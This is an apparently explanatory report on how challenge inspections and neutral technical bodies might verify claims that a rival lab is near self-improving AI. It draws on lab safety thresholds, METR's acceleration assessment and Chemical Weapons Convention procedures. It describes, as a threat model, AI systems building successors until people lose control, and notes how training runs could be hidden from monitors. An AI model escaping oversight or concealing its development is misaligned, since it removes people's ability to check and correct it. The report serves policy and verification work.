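# Challenge inspections and neutral technical bodies for testing claims of AI breakthroughs

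## The problem: one side says its rival is close to self-improving AI

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit by inspectors to a named place at another state's request. A neutral technical body is a standing group of experts that measures and reports on a disputed fact and answers to neither the accuser nor the accused. Both ideas draw heavily on arms control, where states that distrust each other need facts that neither can make up. As of December 2026, neither exists for artificial intelligence (AI).

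Suppose several states have agreed to hold back the most dangerous AI development, and one of them announces that another has reached, or is about to reach, AI that improves itself. This kind of announcement is a breakthrough claim. It could be true, but it could as easily be an honest mistake or a lie, and the governments that hear it may have only days to decide how to respond. Challenge inspections and neutral technical bodies might one day have to settle such a dispute.

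### The basic terms

Self-improving AI is AI that can design and build its own more capable successor with little or no human work. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, because each successor could then build the next. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, applies the term only to a system that does the whole job autonomously. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, while people still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

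Anthropic describes two possible futures that an outsider might struggle to tell apart. In one, AI does most of the engineering and runs most of the experiments, but people still set research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or more. In the other, AI systems build their own successors and people mainly oversee the work. The pace of progress would then depend on the supply of chips and the discovery of more efficient methods. The particular danger here is that small faults in a model's behaviour could compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

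In a restraint agreement, states or companies agree to slow, limit or stop some kinds of AI development. Anthropic thinks a meaningful one would need several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The parties would have to settle in advance what would start the pause, what would end it and who would adjudicate.

They would also need verification, the process by which one party gains justified confidence that another is doing what it agreed to do. Anthropic treats detectability as a lower standard. Roughly, a state detects something when it notices unusual activity at a rival's laboratory, and verifies it when it can establish whether that activity breaks the agreement. Anthropic expects even detection to be much harder for AI than for other technologies. Developers can hide a training run (the long computation that produces a model) far more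 easily than an army can hide a missile silo, and the inputs have many innocent uses. A developer that secretly continues while others pause could also take the lead. Anthropic cites as a success the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, but adds that such regimes took decades to build. Anthropic is one of the companies that a restraint agreement would bind, so it is well informed about what outsiders could check but also has a stake in the question.

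Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the computing work they do. It is the natural thing for an outsider to look for, because 100,000 chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, whereas code fits on a laptop. A state can partly do this without anyone's permission by using its national technical means, which are its own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence (the interception of communications). These tools can probably show that a large data centre exists and is running. They are much less likely to show what the chips are computing, and no satellite photograph can show whether a person or a program chose the next experiment.

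### Where things stood in December 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), opposes a general pause but calls for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow down, arguing that doing so would help China catch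 up, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* for the Associated Press.

US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording, which is nearly identical except that the American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the US expected the two sides to exchange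 practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks. Neither Xiong nor AsiaOne mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether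 officials held one in November or what they decided if they did.

None of this gives either country a right to inspect the other, and no treaty lets a government send inspectors into a foreign AI laboratory. The dialogue also contains no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The incident channel is a poor substitute for inspections. Bessent described it as a way for a government to warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models, not as a way to accuse the other. Public materials do not specify who would staff the channel or what counts as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

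### An invented case

The following case is invented, and so are both states in it.

State A and State B have signed a restraint agreement that covers self-improving AI. State A now says that AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) have been running the research at State B's largest laboratory for six weeks, using 100,000 chips. It also says that the agents will design the laboratory's next model without human involvement. State B replies that the agents only write code.

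Both sides accept that agents are working in the laboratory. If B is telling the truth, the laboratory resembles Anthropic in May 2026, where AI wrote most of the code and people chose the direction of the work. If A is right, people no longer choose that direction. The buildings and the electricity bill could be the same in either case. Six weeks on 100,000 chips is about 100 million chip-hours, and a large laboratory could plausibly use that much on work that the agreement allows.

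A may also refuse to show its evidence, which might come from an informer or an intercepted message, for fear of losing the source. Other governments would then have only A's word against B's. A US-China-style incident channel alone would let A make the accusation and B deny it, but would give them no way to settle the dispute.

### Why an untested claim is dangerous

A has to act before it knows whether its rival is close to self-improving AI. It can keep to the agreement, or it can race by setting its own laboratories to work on self-improving AI. A small calculation shows how weak A's suspicion can be and still lead it to race. The numbers are invented, and each one represents a loss to A.

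| | The claim is false | The claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the agreement | 0 (restraint continues) | 100 (B takes a decisive lead) |
| A races | 10 (restraint ends for nothing) | 40 (a dangerous race, but A is not left behind) |

Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to the claim. A's expected loss is 100*p* if it keeps to the agreement and 40*p* + 10(1 − *p*) if it races. Racing has the lower expected loss once *p* exceeds one in seven, or about 14%, so A could think the claim is probably false and still have a reason to race.

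More generally, if A loses *C* by racing over a false alarm, *L* by being left behind, and *D* by racing when the claim is true, then A does better by racing whenever *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L* − *D*).

One could reasonably object that 10 is far too low a value for the harm of wrecking the agreement. If self-improving AI is as dangerous as the signatories thought when they signed, a needless race could be a disaster for everyone, including A. Raising *C* from 10 to 60 raises the threshold from 14% to 50%. The result depends heavily on how a government weighs a needless race against being left behind, and governments will differ. Trump's argument that a slowdown would help China catch up emphasizes the danger of being left behind, and that emphasis lowers the threshold.

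B can reason the same way. Even if its laboratory has done nothing wrong, B sees A preparing to race, concludes that A may soon break through, and now has its own reason to start. A false warning of a race can therefore start one. It also gives a government that is tired of the agreement an excuse to leave and blame somebody else, at least for as long as nobody can refute it.

A third option for A is to wait for the result of a check, which we assume for now is always right. If the claim is false, A loses nothing by waiting. If it is true, A still ends up in the race, but has lost some ground to B. Let *w* be the harm this does to A. With the numbers in the table, waiting is better than racing at once if *w* is less than 10(1 − *p*) / *p*. That limit is 10 if A is 50% sure of its claim, and about 1.1 if A is 90% sure.

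Speed therefore matters most when the accuser is already nearly convinced, which is probably also when it is most likely to make an accusation. A check that takes months may be useless to a state that thinks it has weeks. The assumption of a perfect check is also generous, because inspectors miss things. And A has no reason to wait for a finding it would not believe.

### Four questions

In arms control terms, A is the requesting state and B is the inspected state. The answers to four questions determine whether a check could keep both states in their agreement.

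1. What exactly does A allege? No inspector can look up whether a laboratory is "close to self-improving AI". The six weeks of agent-run research are a matter of past fact and may have left records. The statement about the next model is a forecast. Somebody has to turn both into propositions that evidence could support or undermine.
2. Who may order a check? If A can order one by itself, it can also use inspections to harass B or to spy on it. If B has to consent, a guilty B can refuse. The parties could hand the decision to an agency or a council of states, and then a good deal depends on who sits there and how they vote.
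3. What may the inspectors see? The most useful evidence is likely to include the laboratory's research plans and experiment records, which are also among the things B least wants a rival to read. Arms control has a partial answer called managed access: rules that let the inspected side shield unrelated secrets while still giving inspectors what they need to answer the question.
4. What is the finding worth? Inspectors who find nothing have not shown that there was nothing to find. A may distrust them, or B may have moved the work elsewhere before they arrived. And a correct report that comes after A has started to race will have to persuade A to stop, which is harder than persuading it to wait.

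## What the allegation means and what evidence could support it

"Close to self-improving AI" can mean at least five different things, some of which are already true of companies that nobody accuses of breaking an agreement. In the invented case, State A could prove that AI writes nearly all of State B's code without proving anything that B denies. A useful check needs statements that are clearly true or false on a given date, and a source of evidence that can show which they are.

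### Five statements in one phrase

| Statement | It is true if | Where most of the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | AI wrote more than half of the lines that the laboratory added to its codebase in the last three months | Code repository |
| AI runs experiments that people choose | Agents set up, launch and write up most experiments, working from a person's brief | Research logs, chip allocation |
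| AI also chooses the experiments | For most of the research computing, no person proposed or picked the experiment before it began | Research logs, planning documents, staff |
| AI research is measurably speeding up | Capabilities rise at least twice as fast as in a baseline period that the parties named in advance | Test scores of released and unreleased models, model weights |
| The speed-up feeds itself | With the supply of chips held constant, AI's own work makes each improvement of a given size arrive sooner than the last | The same scores over several generations of models, chip allocation |

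The cut-offs are arbitrary, and the parties to a restraint agreement would have to pick their own before any dispute began. The distinctions matter more than the cut-offs, because a laboratory where agents run every experiment may still depend on a dozen people for its direction. Research can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing the work, such as a new training method or a bigger budget.

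No single kind of evidence covers all five. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds them can run the model and test what it can do, as government institutes do with some models before release, but the weights don't record what the model has done. Research logs can show who or what launched an experiment, when, and on what instructions, but the laboratory keeps the logs and could edit them. Chip allocation records show which jobs ran on which chips, distinguishing research from serving customers. Staff know things nobody wrote down, such as whether the person who approved a batch of experiments had read it.

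### What the companies treat as a threshold

The leading American laboratories have already had to define something similar in their published safety frameworks, which list the capabilities each company considers dangerous and the precautions it will take when a model reaches them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels of self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". A model is at the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is at the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research, as shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months.

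The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. A model reached the lower one if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reached the higher one if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 includes a numerical test for whether AI progress has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the test has two conditions, and both must be met. Anthropic must observe capabilities improving, or expect them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research, rather than extra compute or some other input, must plausibly explain the difference.

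OpenAI's "High" level is close to "AI runs experiments that people choose". Anthropic's test and DeepMind's lower level concern a measurable speed-up caused by AI. OpenAI's and DeepMind's higher levels involve full automation, which would include choosing the experiments. None of the thresholds strictly requires a self-reinforcing speed-up, which is what most frightens people about self-improving AI.

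Two states could not simply adopt these definitions. A laboratory might be well above Anthropic's factor of two but far below OpenAI's factor of five, and DeepMind's "substantially" has no number attached. Each company also judges for itself whether it has reached its own threshold.

### Who writes the code and runs the experiments

The best public figures on code come from Anthropic, which published them in June 2026. It estimated that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. This estimate is probably low, because the attribution system misses some of Claude's work and because automatic tools, not people, produced some of the remainder. The typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic writes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

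Anthropic tests how well its models run experiments by giving each new one the same code for training a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up. Comparing models on identical code is more informative, and the improvement over those eleven months is very large.

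Other companies look similar, at least on engineering. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, assessed agents inside four frontier laboratories in early 2026 and described the agents in its June progress report as doing significant engineering work (METR, 2026).

Staff opinion is much weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, mentions a smaller internal survey in which one of 18 researchers thought the same model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, it objected that the company's survey of model use was little evidence about overall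 risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

METR has reason to be careful. In its early 2025 trial of software developers, METR (2026) found that tasks took 19% longer when people used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). It believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it can't say by how much. Its newer data is too skewed by a change in who took part, after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. An inspector would probably learn less by asking staff how productive they feel than by asking them who chose a particular experiment.

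Sceptics accept most of these numbers but draw a smaller conclusion. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says that more AI-written code suggests a helpful technology, not "a great leap", and Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, calls the talk of recursive self-improvement a "hype train". The article adds that Anthropic issued its warning days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. The sceptics seem right in one respect that matters for State A, because a laboratory where AI writes 80% or even 99% of the code fits B's denial just as well as A's accusation.

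### Who chooses the experiments

The evidence here is more mixed, and the tests measure rather different kinds of choice.

Anthropic's own measure compares Claude's choice of the next step in a research session with a human researcher's. The company picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose suggestion was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the person's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% therefore suggests that the models improved, but it is very little evidence about whether AI chooses better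 than people in general.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison, using eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed AI wrote and ran all the code, so that coding skill could not decide the outcome. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

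The score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration.

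TasteVal also leaves out part of what a research director does, because people had already chosen the problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to score, with quick feedback. The same limits apply to a project Anthropic published in April 2026 on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Claude agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week. But people had picked the question and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

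Choosing well also requires knowing which of one's own ideas are likely to work. For *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed five inexpensive experiments based on a recent paper. Before any were run, the agents predicted whether each would meet a set threshold and ranked the five. They were comparatively poor judges of their own proposals.

Together, these results suggest that current models can search as well as an expert, or better, when someone has defined the problem and their attempts can be scored quickly. They seem less reliable at judging which of their own ideas are worth trying, though that weakness may not last. This weakness is consistent with METR's early 2026 assessment of four laboratories, cited in *rTaste*, which turned up no sign that any of the four left its research priorities or its spending to agents. If A is right about B, B has gone well beyond what those laboratories were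 doing.

### Whether research is speeding up

The most thorough outside attempt to answer this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), done at Anthropic's invitation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

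METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's method of combining many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the drop: Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

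METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up might be confined to tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's own team disagreed about some of the conclusions. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

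Even with this access, people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its November filing to sell shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.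 Two hostile governments could certainly disagree over a figure this close to a threshold, since even a willing company and a friendly evaluator can.

There is also a good argument that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, separates the compute that trains the final model, which METR ruled out as a cause, from the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which

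software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. A rise in research compute can therefore make AI's contribution look much bigger than it was, and Tadepalli estimates that AI's true share of the acceleration is below 50%. Even if AI caused the extra spending on chips, an agreement that limited research compute would have prevented a good part of the speed-up.

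Outside measurements are less dramatic. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Acceleration from a new kind of model doesn't necessarily mean that AI is doing the research. The American think tank IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up, whereas Anthropic's own did. This may be partly because outsiders mostly test released models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. State A would normally see only what B releases.

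### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Suppose an improvement of a certain size used to take six months. If agents halve that time once, later improvements take three months each, and research proceeds at a faster but steady pace. If instead every improvement takes 20% less time than the last, the intervals run 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 and so on. An endless series of such improvements would fit into 30 months, although some limit would presumably stop it first. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single measured doubling of research speed isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

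Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links. Better AI has to supply more research labour. More labour has to produce more research, which fails if experiments have to wait for chips. And more research has to produce better AI, which fails if ideas get harder to find. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first link, but only slight evidence that a shortage of chips will not slow progress later. On this view, full automation of AI research looks nearer than before, but a runaway acceleration after it remains far from certain.

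METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year. According to Chan and Huamani, it also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year, but nobody has yet measured this compounding.

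### Why counting chips does not settle it

Outsiders can see a large data centre, but the number of chips may not show whether a developer has made a breakthrough, because better methods can make a model more capable without any new buildings. METR's assessment found that Anthropic's models improved faster and that growth in training compute did not explain why.

In the invented case, six weeks on 100,000 chips comes to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (a plausible rate for an H100). That is enough to train a frontier model as California's AI law SB 53 defines one (more than 10^26 operations), or to run about 2.5 million projects of the size that TasteVal allows. The total is the same whether B used it for one training run that people had planned for a year or for millions of small experiments that agents devised.

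Compute still matters because, as Tadepalli argues, researchers need it for their experiments. But an inspector should ask for records of what the chips were doing and treat the size of the data centre as background.

Similarly, even perfect tests of B's models would not reveal who had been choosing the experiments. Benchmark scores could show how capable the models are, and a series of scores could show how fast they are improving.

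### State A's allegation, rewritten

State A alleges that B's agents ran research for six weeks and predicts that B's next model will be designed without people, while B admits only that its agents write code. A testable version of the allegation has to leave out the word "close". A measured speed-up is also a poor basis for an urgent check, because METR needed eleven weeks and a cooperative company to get an estimate that still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. That leaves three statements about what B has done and what it has authorised. The exact numbers are again only examples.

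1. *Over the six weeks, AI agents launched research jobs that took up, on average, at least 80,000 of the 100,000 chips.* The evidence is in the chip allocation records, which inspectors could compare with the laboratory's electricity use. If this is true, B's agents do more than write code, but people may still have chosen every experiment.
2. *For more than half of the computing time in those jobs, no person proposed the experiment or picked it from a set of alternatives before it started.* The evidence is in the research logs, the planning documents and the memories of staff. Approving a long list of experiments in one click should not count as picking them, or B could satisfy the rule with one tired employee.
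3. *On the day of the inspection, agents have permission to settle the design of the next model and start training it without a person's approval.* This turns A's forecast into a fact about the present. The evidence is in the training plans and in the settings that control who, or what, can start a large run. Tests on the model weights could add whether the agents are capable of doing the job, since permission means little if they are not.

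## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms control already has a procedure for checking, within days, one state's allegation against another. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997 and has 193 member states, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Any member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a challenge inspection, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency in The Hague that the treaty created.

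No state has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. The rules are precise enough to copy into an AI agreement, but the evidence on how they would work comes from exercises and from cases in which governments chose to do something else.

### How it differs from other inspections

Most OPCW inspections are routine. A state declares its relevant sites, such as chemical plants or old weapons stores, and inspectors visit them to check the declaration. Inspectors made about 6,600 of these visits between April 1997 and October 2017, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The host state knows which sites it declared and can prepare for a visit. If another state suspects a violation, it can request a challenge inspection of any location, declared or not.

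In an investigation of alleged use, inspectors go to the area where somebody may have used a chemical weapon, take samples and interview the injured. They try to establish whether a chemical attack took place, and may never see the factory that supplied the weapon. Greengarden describes the investigation as something the victim state requests, which is little help when a government uses chemical weapons against its own people. However, Article IX of the Convention allows another member to make a challenge request about alleged use, and the inspectors then follow the rules for such an investigation instead of the timetable below.

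### The first five days

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention creates the right to a challenge inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes the article as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the time limits and detailed rules, and the same site publishes it as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

The accuser sends its request to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, and to the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states that oversees compliance. The request must name the accused state, the point of entry (usually an international airport), the size and type of the site, and the observer the accuser would like to send. It must also describe the suspected breach and give "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The treaty sets no standard of proof, and the accuser does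 not have to reveal its sources, as a workshop of 28 experts noted in Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). The accuser can also withhold the exact location at first, but must provide it in time for the Director-General to pass it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

Governments disagree about whether a state must ask for clarification before requesting a challenge inspection. Under Article IX, members "should, whenever possible" try to settle their doubts by consultation, and a state has up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. China, Iran and Russia have treated this step as a condition of any challenge. The European Union treats it as advice and seems to have the better case. Greengarden reports that the negotiators replaced "shall" with the weaker wording, and the same sentence protects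 the right to request a challenge inspection. Ten days' warning would give a guilty state plenty of time to remove evidence.

No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the inspection team. Most of the deadlines are counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry.

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General has sent the accused state the request and the location |
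| 12 | The accused state has begun to record all vehicles leaving the site |
| 24 | The accused state has accepted the accuser's perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | The accused state has brought the team to the perimeter, where the team starts watching the exits |
| 108 | The team has access inside the perimeter that the accuser asked for |
| 192 | The team has finished, if it got in at hour 108 and used its full 84 hours |

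The perimeter is the line around the site to be inspected. The accused state may propose a different perimeter from the accuser's, but it must contain the whole of the accuser's. Greengarden expects that Syria would have offered a narrower perimeter, which Part X does not allow. A larger perimeter can still help the accused state, because it keeps the inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait and leaves more ground on which to hide things. If the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the accused state's perimeter becomes final. The 108-hour limit consists of these 72 hours and the 36 allowed for reaching the site. The US Defense Department regards the full 108 hours as an absolute right, though Tucker calls this controversial. The limits are much shorter for most declared sites, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and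 the briefing before it enters can last no more than three hours.

Monitoring of the site's exits is a weak point. The accused state does this monitoring until the inspectors arrive, and Tucker reports that the OPCW gives it no credibility. The inspectors then log, photograph and film the traffic and may check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on lorries carrying drums. That is a sensible way to look for tonnes of nerve agent, but it would miss documents carried out in a car.

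### Managed access and the report

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate over what they may see. The accused state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. In the United States, officials need a separate criminal warrant for each owner of a private site who refuses entry. Most other countries do not require a warrant.

Part X gives examples of how managed access can shield unrelated secrets. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. It may ask inspectors to choose a fixed number of rooms instead of seeing all of them, or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent, perhaps by lifting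 part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from a doorway. It may not use these protections to conceal a violation.

Limits on access can still keep a lot of information from inspectors. In a hypothetical case discussed at a workshop, the host let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If only one room had held the evidence, they would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. Several participants said the inspectors should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms. Random selection works better for a row of identical storage bunkers.

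Chemical analysis has a similar problem. The OPCW uses software that hides part of the results to protect trade secrets. On the strictest setting, it reports only whether the sample contains a chemical from the treaty's list of the most dangerous ones. The chemist cannot see which chemical it is or whether the machine is working properly, and a new nerve agent not on the list would not show up. The workshop suggested running the full analysis in front of the host instead, which seems a better compromise if the host trusts the inspectors to keep the results confidential.

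The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and the report goes to both states and the Council. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask for confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons to be removed. The final report is due within 30 days. It covers the facts and how much access and cooperation the team received, including any refusal to open a building or admit the accuser's observer.

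Under Article IX, the Council judges whether anyone broke the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The only specific penalty Article IX mentions for abuse is that the accuser may have to pay some of the cost of the inspection.

### A vote to stop, not a vote to start

The Council can stop an inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. The accuser and the accused cannot vote but still count toward the 41, so if both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection. Nine members could let the inspection go ahead by abstaining, missing the meeting or waiting too long for instructions from home. Missed meetings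 and late instructions are quite likely, because in 2002 many of the representatives were based in Brussels rather than The Hague.

The Council needs a two-thirds majority of its members for other decisions of substance (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). If starting a challenge inspection required the same majority, the accuser would have to find 28 votes among the 39, and 12 members could prevent the inspection by not voting.

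Under the treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, so delay and indecision help the accuser. If members had to vote to start an inspection, delay and indecision would help the accused. A powerful state could probably find a dozen governments that would prefer not to offend it, so that rule would protect the states whose cheating would be most dangerous. The treaty's rule does make it easy to launch a bad request, and the Council can do little about that until afterwards. It is still the better rule for an allegation that may be urgent, though a vote cannot make a state let inspectors in.

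### What the exercises showed

By 2002 at least eight countries had held practice inspections, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, some with OPCW staff taking part. The most encouraging lesson came from British government sites, where the organisers concluded that no building was too sensitive for at least limited access, although they had to prepare each site carefully. The British experience is decent evidence against one of the main objections to such inspections, that some places are too secret to inspect.

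Other lessons were about people. Inspectors grew suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt they were being led. In one British exercise the person playing the accuser's observer had a list of secrets to collect, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He then called a press conference and accused them of a cover-up. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

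Most of these exercises used about ten inspectors. The workshop that Tucker records imagined a 700-acre chemical complex that would need 30 inspectors. In this scenario, two airlines flew there daily with ten free seats each, so the whole team could not have arrived on the same day. The workshop recommended sending a small advance party to watch the gates. It also heard that inspectors could collect and analyse only about five to seven samples on site in their 84 hours, so they would need a fairly good idea of where to look.

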